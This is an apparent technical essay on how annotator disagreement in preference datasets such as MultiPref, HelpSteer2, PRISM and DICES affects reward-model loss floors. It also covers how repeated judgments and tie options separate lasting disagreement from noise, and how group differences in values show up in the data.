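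We can estimate agreement and the loss floor for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 from their kappas. If annotators could only pick a side, and each side won about equally often, kappa would equal $2a-1$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. MultiPref's kappa of 0.268 would then correspond to 63% agreement and a floor of 0.51 to 0.55 nats. HelpSteer2's 0.389 would correspond to 69% agreement and a floor of 0.42 to 0.48 nats. These estimates are rough because the reported kappas also count ties and differences in preference strength as disagreement.

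MultiPref's share of diverging pairs gives a lower estimate. If all four annotators always picked a side and 39% of pairs had at least one vote for each response, the floor would be 0.31 to 0.36 nats. This is probably too low, since the 39% excludes mild disagreements and, on many pairs, fewer than four annotators picked a side. Both estimates use the same annotations, and most of the difference between them comes from how they treat ties and slight preferences.

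The average majority share is also an unreliable measure of disagreement when each pair has few annotators. If four annotators toss coins, the majority averages 69%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports average majority shares of 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for a part of the Reddit summary data with more than seven annotators per comparison. MultiPref's figure is below 69%, probably because votes for a tie count toward the total but not toward either side. Entering 63% into the entropy formula would give 0.659 nats, which is almost certainly too high. For the Reddit summaries, eight annotators tossing coins would average only 64%, so the 84% reflects real agreement.

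### How reward models handle contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would predict a probability near one half for pairs on which people disagree and one closer to 0 or 1 for pairs on which they agree. *Diverging Preferences* tests this with reward models based on Llama-3-8B, using 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The researchers trained some models on the majority label and others on every annotator's label separately.

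The models were nearly as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. For example, a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's majority ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 points apart when they had significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 points apart when most of them saw a tie. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner for 73% of agreed pairs and 76% of strongly contested ones.

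The researchers then tried models that predict a spread of scores for each response. Their version improves on the earlier distributional method by predicting how likely an annotator is to report a tie, a slight preference or a significant one, and by training on the full distribution of answers. It also lets the scores of two similar responses rise and fall together. A separate model for HelpSteer2 predicts how many annotators would give a response each of the five ratings.

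The table shows how often each model predicted individual annotators' preferences correctly, and how well it detected strongly contested pairs. The detection score is the probability that a model rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random other pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
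| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier distributional method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New distributional method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ordinary Bradley-Terry models do slightly worse than guessing at detecting pairs that divide people. One reason may be that a small score difference can mean either that a pair divides people or that everyone considers it a tie. The distributional models can separate these cases and improve detection by up to 0.16, and the new versions do so with little or no loss of accuracy. The text of a pair therefore contains some information about whether it will divide people, which the Bradley-Terry models do not capture.

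A detection score of 0.648 is still modest, but even a perfect model would not reach 1. If annotators split 80 to 20 on a pair, four of them will all choose the same response 41% of the time. The same pair may count as agreed or contested, depending on which four people judged it.

If a model doesn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones, its loss can plateau considerably higher. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset split 95 to 5 and the other half 55 to 45. A model that predicts 75% for the favored response on every pair is right on average, but its loss is 0.562 nats, while the floor is 0.443. Someone who read the plateau as the floor would overestimate the entropy by about a quarter.

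The accuracies in the table allow a rough comparison with the best possible result. Agreement of 63% on MultiPref implies a Bayes error between 24% and 37%, and the best model was wrong on 34% of labels. For HelpSteer2, the Bayes error would be between 19% and 31%, and the best model was wrong on 32%. The HelpSteer2 model's error may be only about 1 percentage point above the minimum if disagreement is concentrated in some pairs, or 13 points above it if disagreement is spread evenly over all of them.

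Comparing losses directly is harder, because Fang and colleagues trained reward models on the vote shares in MultiPref but reported their losses on other benchmarks. One of these models, an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, had a loss of 0.663 nats on PPE-P, about 0.11 above the upper estimate of MultiPref's floor. That gap could come from what the model failed to learn or from differences between the two groups of annotators. Training the same kind of model on majority labels instead raised the loss to 0.911 nats, evidently because the model became overconfident. With HelpSteer2 as the training data, however, majority labels gave a lower loss than vote shares, at 0.669 nats against 0.732.

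Halpern and colleagues train several reward models and let each cast a vote, aiming to match the share of annotators who prefer each response. On all four of their datasets, combinations of two to four models matched held-out vote shares better than any single model could if it had to give its whole vote to one response in each pair. That comparison is weak, because an ordinary reward model can match a three-to-one split exactly by predicting 75%. Halpern and colleagues also point out that the models in a combination need not correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations can produce the same vote shares.

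Even a perfect prediction of the vote share also has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$ with $n$ annotators per pair, because the observed share varies by chance. For the Paris pair with four annotators, this is 0.0525. This error shrinks as more people vote, unlike the minimum expected log loss on a single annotator's choice.

### How filtering hides disagreement

The HelpSteer2 figures in *Diverging Preferences* come from annotations that were not in the original release. That release contained 10,681 pairs and left out many of the most contested ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how the team at the chip company NVIDIA prepared it:

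1. Three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it.
2. The team kept only the three most similar sets of ratings.
3. The annotation company removed annotators it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others.
4. The team dropped pairs on which the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total.

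Selection removed about half of all annotations. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and the first rounds of selection, and to 0.791 by the end. Some of the increase probably reflects better work by the annotators, but some is automatic, because keeping the most similar annotations raises agreement whatever the reason for the differences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ratings can also differ because of subjectivity or individual preferences.

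The effect is even clearer in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), for which annotators compared the same responses directly. They chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), without the option of zero because the researchers wanted to discourage neutral answers. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and removed pairs on which these differed by more than two points. It reached 0.878 when they also excluded the 22% of pairs for which the rounded average of the three answers was zero.

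These rules remove every disagreement about which response is better. If the remaining answers differ by at most two points, people on opposite sides can only have answered −1 and 1. Three such answers average one third or minus one third, which rounds to zero, so the last step excludes the pair. A soft-label estimate based on the answers retained for training pairs would therefore give a loss floor of zero, whereas the raw kappa suggests a floor of roughly 0.35 to 0.42 nats.

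A reward model trained on the filtered labels would still not reach zero, because chance can decide which side wins. Suppose five people judge the Paris pair, 70% of all annotators prefer the long answer, and the researchers keep three matching votes. There will always be three, since five votes for two options can't split any more evenly than three to two. The long answer wins 84% of the time and the short one 16%. We then have three very different figures for the same pair:

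| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Entropy of one annotator's choice | 0.611 |
| Lowest loss when predicting the winner of the vote | 0.445 |
| Floor estimated from the three retained votes | 0 |

A researcher who compared a model's loss of 0.445 with the estimated floor of zero would conclude the model had a lot left to learn. If they instead treated 0.445 as the entropy of individual choices, they would underestimate how much people disagree.

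*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor, uses similar rules. It has 40,476 pairs, each judged by three to five people from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The reported kappa is 0.890, but only after the researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and removed pairs where these still differed widely. They take such differences as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had overlooked something. The published data include pairs with an average preference of zero, but the researchers left these out when training their reward models.

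Annotators in HelpSteer3-Preference also used the scale differently for different types of task. Moderately strong preferences were most common for general, science and programming prompts, while preferences for multilingual prompts clustered near zero. The researchers suggest that the two annotation companies may have trained their workers differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection of chats. Neither explanation fully fits, because HelpSteer2's annotators worked for the same company as those who rated the general, science and programming prompts but also gave ratings near zero, and the programming prompts came from the same old collection as the multilingual ones. A rule that removes pairs with large gaps between annotators' ratings will therefore remove more pairs when annotators tend to express strong preferences, even if they disagree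 about which response is better just as often.

Many researchers remove further disagreement when preparing data for their experiments. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side and discard evenly split pairs, which leaves about 8,000 MultiPref pairs. *ResponseRank* ignores ties in training and testing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which collected preferences from 87 people, tests its models only on pairs that someone judged "much better", because weaker preferences proved too inconsistent. These choices are reasonable for comparing training methods, but each lowers the loss floor of the remaining data.

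Removing contested pairs doesn't always help training either. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each and tested them on a random sample of other comparisons. The model trained on the most contested comparisons learned slowly and did worst. But the model trained on a mixture of agreement levels was more accurate than the one trained on the

comparisons with the highest agreement, and was the most accurate of the four. They suggest that people agree most easily when one summary is obviously bad, so a model trained only on those cases learns little about finer differences in quality.

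## Asking the same person twice and allowing ties

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show how often two people disagree about a pair, but not how often one person would change their own answer. If an annotator picks the short Paris answer, we can show them the same pair again next week to find out whether this is a lasting taste. We can also add a "no preference" button to find out whether they prefer either answer at all. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these two changes together supply the information missing from anonymous votes.

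### Subtracting people's disagreement with themselves

As before, choosing the first response scores +1 and choosing the second scores −1. The product of two scores is 1 if the answers match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − average product)/2.

For two random annotators, the average product is $\mu^2$, because their answers are independent and each averages $\mu$. For one annotator who answers twice, it is $m^2$, where $m$ is that person's own average, as long as each answer is a fresh draw from the person's tendencies. The mean of $m^2$ over all annotators is $\mu^2+\tau$, because persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of $m$. The two disagreement rates are therefore:

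$$D_{\text{between}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{within}}=\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves:

$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose two random annotators disagree about the Paris pair 40% of the time, and an annotator who sees it twice gives different answers 15% of the time. Then $\tau$ is twice the gap of 25 percentage points, or 0.5. The total variance of the labels is $1-\mu^2$, which is twice the rate of disagreement between people, or 0.8. Persistent disagreement accounts for 0.5 of that 0.8, or about 63% of the variance. The remaining 0.3 is within-person noise, including any coin tosses by people who have no preference.

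If these rates are averages over many pairs, 40% disagreement between people puts the loss floor at 0.555 to 0.590 nats for a predictor that isn't given the annotator's identity. With 15% disagreement within people, a predictor given every annotator's tendencies could reach 0.208 to 0.283 nats. Differences between people would then account for 0.27 to 0.38 nats of the floor, a figure that could not be learned from any number of anonymous choices.

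### Adding a "no preference" button

Repeats can't distinguish people who waver from people who don't care, because both give unpredictable answers. The button can. The table returns to the three populations that all produce a 50/50 vote:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers | Share choosing "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
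| Two equal, firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With the button, $\alpha$, the share of hidden ties, is the share of annotators who press it, and $\mu$ is the share choosing the first response minus the share choosing the second. If 62% pick the long Paris answer, 18% pick the short one and 20% press the button, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\mu$ is 0.44. Forcing a choice would split the undecided evenly and give a 72–28 split, which matches the 40% disagreement rate in the example above.

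Each method leaves a gap that the other fills. Repeats alone show that $\tau$ is 0.5 in this example, but hidden ties could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The button alone shows that hidden ties are 0.2, but $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Together, they divide the label variance of 0.8 into three parts:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Persistent disagreement | 0.5 |
| Hidden ties, settled by a coin toss | 0.2 |
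| Other changes of answer by the same person | 0.1 |

Offering the tie button on both occasions shows whether the same people abstain each time. If a fifth of annotators never have a preference and the rest always do, 20% will press it twice, but only 4% will if every annotator has a one-in-five chance of pressing it each time. Saravanan and colleagues show that such data also reveal whether people who often abstain tend to favor a different response, when they do choose, than people who rarely abstain do.

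A single tie button doesn't distinguish people who find the two answers equally good from people who can't compare them. Separate buttons would, if annotators used them as intended. A tie button may also change behavior, since a tired annotator can press it to avoid deciding. Some of the 26% of MultiPref annotations that are ties may therefore hide preferences that a forced choice would have revealed.

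### How many repeats a study needs

Suppose a developer wants to personalize a model's answers to a pair if $\tau$ is above some threshold. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how much data would be enough to make the right decision, given the margin $\Gamma$ by which the true values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ differ from their thresholds. For $Q$ comparisons and a failure probability of $\delta$, the sufficient number of repeat pairs per comparison (two answers from the same person) is:

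$$n_R \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

For a single comparison with a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 15,300 repeat pairs, about 61,300 ordinary single answers and 960 answers with the button.

These figures are conservative because the proof requires the average product of people's repeated answers to be within 0.025 of its true value, although the margin is 0.1, and uses a bound that holds for any distribution of answers. If the vote share is already known accurately, a normal approximation suggests that about 270 repeat pairs would put the estimate of $\tau$ on the right side of the threshold 95% of the time. In the simulations, a rule using both repeat pairs and answers with the button reliably recovered the right action with at most 64 of each per comparison, whereas the formula gives about 9,000 repeat pairs at that margin.

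Having even 270 people judge each pair twice is unrealistic for a dataset with thousands of pairs, so researchers have to pool repeats across pairs. This is easy because the identity still holds after averaging, so the average gap between the two disagreement rates is half the average $\tau$. A study could take 1,000 pairs and, for each pair, ask one person twice and a second person once. If the two people disagreed on 40% of pairs and the first person changed their answer on 15%, the standard error of the average $\tau$ would be about 0.04.

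Pooling loses information about individual pairs. An average $\tau$ of 0.5 could mean moderate lasting disagreement on every pair, or two firm camps on half of the pairs and no lasting disagreement on the rest. Pooling can also give a badly wrong $\tau$ unless researchers compare different people's answers to the same pair. If everyone agrees on every pair and the first response wins half of them, each person's repeated answers match, but the pooled vote is 50/50. Calculating the disagreement between people from that vote would give a $\tau$ of 1, even though nobody disagrees.

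Asking the same person twice costs little. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each would pay $250 for 500 repeats. But if each item has only one annotator, the project would need a similar sum for second opinions before it could estimate $\tau$. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to measure individual consistency. That is enough to spot people who answer at random but not to rank the others, because even 20 repeats give a standard error of eight percentage points for someone who matches their own answers 85% of the time.

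### Measuring flips in toxicity labels

The largest body of repeated judgments comes from content moderation. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit in which 4 to 10 annotators judged whether each of 1.8 million online comments was toxic. The dataset includes 100,696 repeated annotations. Annotators judged single comments rather than preference pairs, but each judgment was still a choice between two options, so the same mathematics applies.

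The researchers wanted to recover each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times with no memory of earlier answers. They call the chance that a recorded label differs from it the flip rate, $f$. Two answers from one person disagree if exactly one of them is flipped, which happens with probability $r = 2f(1-f)$. Solving for the flip rate gives:

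$$f=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Few comments had enough repeats to estimate $r$ for each one, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by the share of annotators who called them toxic. In the group where this share was between 55% and 60%, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 17.6%. Two different people would disagree about 49% of the time on such comments, so $\tau$ would be about 0.4 out of a label variance of 0.98. This estimate is rough, because a share based on 4 to 10 votes is imprecise, but it suggests that less than half of the variation on closely contested comments was persistent.

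The flip rate can then correct the vote. If a share $p$ of labels say "toxic", the estimated share of primary labels is:

$$p^*=\frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

This reverses the random-flip formula from the ROPO experiments, so a 60–40 vote with a flip rate of 17.6% becomes about 65–35. Developers using robust DPO could also estimate the flip rate from repeats instead of having to assume it.

Many datasets have no repeats, so the researchers also tried to estimate flips from patterns across annotators. They used singular value decomposition, a technique from recommender systems, to predict each person's label from the labels of people with similar histories, and treated every wrong prediction as a flip:

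| Method | Average flip rate, Jigsaw |
|---|---|
| Repeated answers | 0.122 |
| Patterns, tested on the training labels | 0.163 |
| Patterns, tested on held-out labels | 0.222 |

Without repeats, the estimate is a third higher at best and almost twice as high at worst. The gap was wider on a dataset of web pages rated for adult content, where the estimate was 0.226 from patterns and 0.054 from repeats. The pattern method can't predict a taste that nobody else shares, so it counts that taste as noise, just as a latent-class model does. It also makes mistakes when annotators have labeled too few items.

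Gordon and colleagues report that accounting for disagreement lowers ROC AUC on the toxicity task from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The two figures describe different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 against the usual combined labels. The 0.73 is for a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority's answer, scored against individual primary labels. A fairer comparison uses a single real model that the researchers trained, whose score fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

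Only a small part of this drop seems to come from people contradicting themselves. The hypothetical classifier had an AUC of 0.697 when scored against the raw individual labels, and removing the estimated flips raised it to only 0.734. If those flip rates are right, most of the shortfall from a perfect score is lasting disagreement. With the higher flip rates from the pattern method, the AUC was 0.806, so even a moderate error in the estimated noise changes how much disagreement appears to be real.

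The researchers checked their method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labeled the same comment at least three times. They used the person's most common answer as the primary label. The observed flip rate was 10.1%, close to the 11.2% estimated from grouped repeats, while the pattern method gave 13.6%. But correcting ordinary labels closed only 27% of the gap between the measured accuracy and its value under the primary labels, and 36% of the gap for AUC.

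Pooling can also distort the estimated flip rate, because the formula contains a square root. Suppose half of annotators never flip and the other half toss a coin. On average, they contradict themselves 25% of the time. From this the formula gives a flip rate of 14.6%, but the true average flip rate is 25%. Averaging the disagreement rates themselves avoids this problem, which is a good reason to report $D_{\text{between}}$ and $D_{\text{within}}$ alongside any estimated flip rate.

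### Repeated ratings of chatbot replies

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether the answers in preference datasets are preferences at all. They draw on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

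They looked for similar behavior in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Some annotators had rated exactly the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The researchers took 44 cases in which the scores were at least 15 points apart and sorted them into four types:

| Type | What happened | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no real view but gave a score anyway | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
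| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cared but hadn't made up their mind | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

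A non-attitude is much like a hidden tie, while a constructed preference is within-person noise that still carries some information about what the person cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend discarding or downweighting non-attitudes and treating constructed preferences as weak evidence.

The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the counts show what kinds of inconsistency occur but not how common they are. The 57% that were non-attitudes are a share of these cases, not of all annotations or even of all repeated ones. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they could see no plausible reason for anyone to have a preference about them. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference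 could produce the same scores.

In a broader count, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs of ratings by the same person, or 20%, were at least 15 points apart. This is closer to a rate of self-disagreement, but it still can't replace $D_{\text{within}}$, because an annotator who gives a reply 87 points one day and 54 another might prefer it to the same alternative on both days.

PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, contains no repeated items, so the researchers compared different wordings of what they judged to be the same request. Across three such pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Rewording makes people less likely to remember their earlier answer, but the two prompts may not be equivalent. The average ratings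 of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so annotators may have seen a difference in danger that the researchers did not.

The researchers found that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. This measure doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt either, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones could look inconsistent.

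The less variable annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the more variable ones changes which views are represented as well as how noisy the ratings are. In simulated votes by five annotators, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when only the less variable annotators voted and for 11 when only the more variable ones did. The 18.6% figure is good evidence that filtering annotators can change the outcome, but it doesn't measure how many verdicts depend on within-person noise.

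### Repeated choices between two responses

The most relevant evidence would come from people choosing twice between the same two model responses, but widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same output. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test in which ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They could call either response "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two "about the same". They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) when they had first called a response slightly better, compared with 74% for the rest.

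A self-disagreement rate of 32% would leave limited room for persistent disagreement. Two random people disagree about a pair at most half the time, so $\tau$ could average at most 0.36 on such pairs. The true limit may be higher, because someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as having changed their answer, but if forced to choose, they would have repeated their first choice about half the time. The 32% is also very uncertain because it comes from just ten people.

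This rate matters a great deal for interpreting existing datasets. By the rough estimate from its kappa, two MultiPref annotators disagree about 37% of the time. The table shows what different rates of self-disagreement would imply:

| Assumed self-disagreement | $\tau$ | Persistent share of label variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 86% |
| 15% | 0.44 | 59% |
| 25% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 32% | 0.10 | 14% |

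The disagreement in MultiPref could therefore be mostly lasting differences or mostly noise, depending on a number that nobody has measured for that dataset. We can't simply use the 32% from the memory study, because that study had different people and different pairs.

People can be much more consistent when they repeat judgments other than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the responses in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, while two different annotators were within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time, depending on the kind of similarity. But similarity is a different question from preference, and on a preference scale a one-point change can turn a slight preference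 into a tie.

### What can spoil the second answer

The identity assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment by someone whose tendencies haven't changed. Memory violates this assumption and makes people look too consistent. Suppose annotators would contradict themselves 30% of the time, but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. The observed rate of self-contradiction falls to 15%. If two different people disagree 40% of the time, the estimate of $\tau$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and disagreement that is mostly noise appears to be mostly lasting. A passing mood can have a similar effect if it influences both answers in one session.

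Waiting longer reduces these problems but gives people time to change their minds. If two equal camps have firm views and 10% of people switch sides between sessions, the self-disagreement rate is 10% and $\tau$ appears to be 0.8 instead of 1. Repeating the question at several intervals can help separate wavering from changes of opinion. Once memory has faded, ordinary wavering should produce about the same self-disagreement after two weeks as after two months, while changes of opinion should make it grow.

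The order of the responses also matters. Suppose 20% of annotators always click the left-hand response and everyone else is undecided, so nobody has a lasting preference for either text. The estimate depends on how the study presents the repeats:

| Order of the responses | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers | Estimated $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone, both times | 48% | 40% | 0.16 |
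| Random each time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Random at first, always swapped on the repeat | 50% | 60% | −0.20 |

If the responses appear in the same order on every repeat, a habit of always clicking the same side counts as persistent disagreement. Swapping the order on every repeat reveals the habit, because people who have it contradict themselves every time, but it makes the estimate of $\tau$ too low. Choosing a new random order each time turns the habit into ordinary noise and gives the correct estimate. A study could use random orders to estimate $\tau$ and compare the swapped and unswapped repeats to measure how common the habit is.

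Even with random orders, a habit of clicking the longer answer or a consistent misreading of the question will still look like a lasting preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every consistency test while answering a different question from everyone else.

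## Whether stable disagreement reflects values

An annotator who picks the short Paris answer every time has a stable preference, but may not have different values from someone who always picks the long one. The annotator may take "better" to mean "more direct", may wrongly believe the date 987 is a mistake, or may simply find short texts easier to read. Repeating the question can't show which explanation is correct.

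In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give an example in which values matter more. A user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply offers comfort through the user's faith, and the other gives secular encouragement. If religious and non-religious annotators consistently choose different replies, their beliefs are a natural explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out the replies' length and tone, and different readings of the message, as causes.

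### Differences between groups of people

PRISM, the source of the inconsistent ratings of "Hello", links people's ratings to detailed information about them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers instructed the models to stay within 50 words, which limits the influence of length on the ratings.

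Background had some effect on what people talked about. With the type of conversation held constant, 11% of the estimated effects were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Model rankings also varied by region. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied considerably. Participants wrote their own prompts, so people in different regions often rated answers to different questions.

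Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for cases where different people had asked the same thing. In one, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked, in effect, whether God exists. Across such cases, people still preferred different answers. The choice of topic therefore can't fully explain the differences, but groups this small don't show how much religion matters.

The researchers also tested whether formatting and refusals to answer could explain the ratings, and found that they explained only 6% of the variance. We can't attribute the other 94% to values, because it also reflects differences in the accuracy of the answers, how generously each person uses the scale, and noise.

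In DICES, a dataset of safety judgments, all raters saw the same conversations, which makes groups easier to compare. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They removed 19 people for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe.

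The history of racist violence in the United States is a plausible reason for this gap. But even here, most of the uncertainty is within the groups. If both groups were the same size, knowing a rater's group would lower the best possible log loss for predicting an "unsafe" rating by 9%, from 0.691 to 0.632 nats. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the reduction is probably smaller for most other conversations.

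Homan and colleagues also fitted statistical models to about 101,000 ratings from 252 people. A model that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 59% of the variance. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%. Demographics could still matter despite the small gain, because the first model already had a separate term for each person's general tendency to call conversations unsafe, whatever its cause. The added variables explain 28% by themselves, but that includes the phase of data collection, which had the largest effect, so the share due to demographics alone is uncertain and could be much lower.

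Models like this can also miss the kind of disagreement in the lynching example. They estimate whether a group calls conversations unsafe more often in general, but a value may affect judgments about only one subject. A strong reaction to a particular conversation falls mostly within the 40% of variance the model leaves unexplained, along with ordinary noise.

Differences in knowledge can also produce lasting disagreement. Safety experts disagreed with the majority of DICES raters on 34% of the 350 conversations, and in nearly all of these cases the experts saw a danger that the majority did not. The experts may have recognized harms that others missed or applied professional guidelines, and neither would mean that they cared more about safety. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

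If members of a group share values, they should agree with each other more than with outsiders. *GRASP* (2023) tests this by dividing agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. In one dataset, men from one region had a ratio of 1.19, so they agreed slightly more among themselves. The ratio was only 0.60 for people aged 30 to 50 from another region. They agreed with each other less than with outsiders, so knowing that someone belonged to this group would not help much in predicting their opinion.

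### Country and everyday requests

Surveys of stated values suggest that country matters more than other background variables. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, to compare how much answers change when one characteristic changes. It measures the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups give the same distribution of answers.

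| Characteristic that changes | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.478 |
| Education | 0.288 |
| Income | 0.281 |
| Age | 0.272 |
| Gender | 0.214 |

But these differences between countries don't necessarily carry over to people's choices among chatbot responses. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. For most prompts, the responses differed along one of the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey. One dimension contrasts traditional and religious values with secular ones, and the other economic and physical security with self-expression.

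People varied widely within every country, but Zhang and colleagues found that the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries. They suggest this is because the prompts were ordinary and non-political, whereas the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. Someone's nationality may therefore predict their views on abortion but not which wedding toast they prefer.

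Choices also differed by country for one of the four responses, a language model's default answer that the researchers had not written to represent a particular value. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The difference could reflect values that the survey didn't measure, but it could also reflect familiarity with the model's style or the quality of the translations.

### Responses that leave little room for values

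The responses shown to annotators also limit how much value disagreement a dataset can show. If both replies to the grieving user are secular, a religious annotator has to decide on other grounds, such as length. The recorded choice then doesn't reflect the value that mattered most to the annotator.

This happens often. Developers usually draw all the responses for a prompt independently from one or more language models. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models tended toward secular and self-expressive answers. On average, a set of four responses included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one that emphasized security 30% of the time. When the researchers instead asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

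They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. A dataset collected this way should contain more value disagreement than an ordinary one, even if the same people annotate both. Neither dataset's rate of disagreement would be a general measure of how much those people's values differ.

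### One value across many choices

Someone may pick the religious reply to the grieving user for many reasons. If the same person also prefers religious answers about weddings, parenting and holidays, their values are a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues looked for such patterns by scoring each choice in their survey and averaging each person's scores. On the first dimension, a secular answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5 and a traditional answer 0. In every country, many people's averages were clearly on one side of the midpoint on both dimensions.

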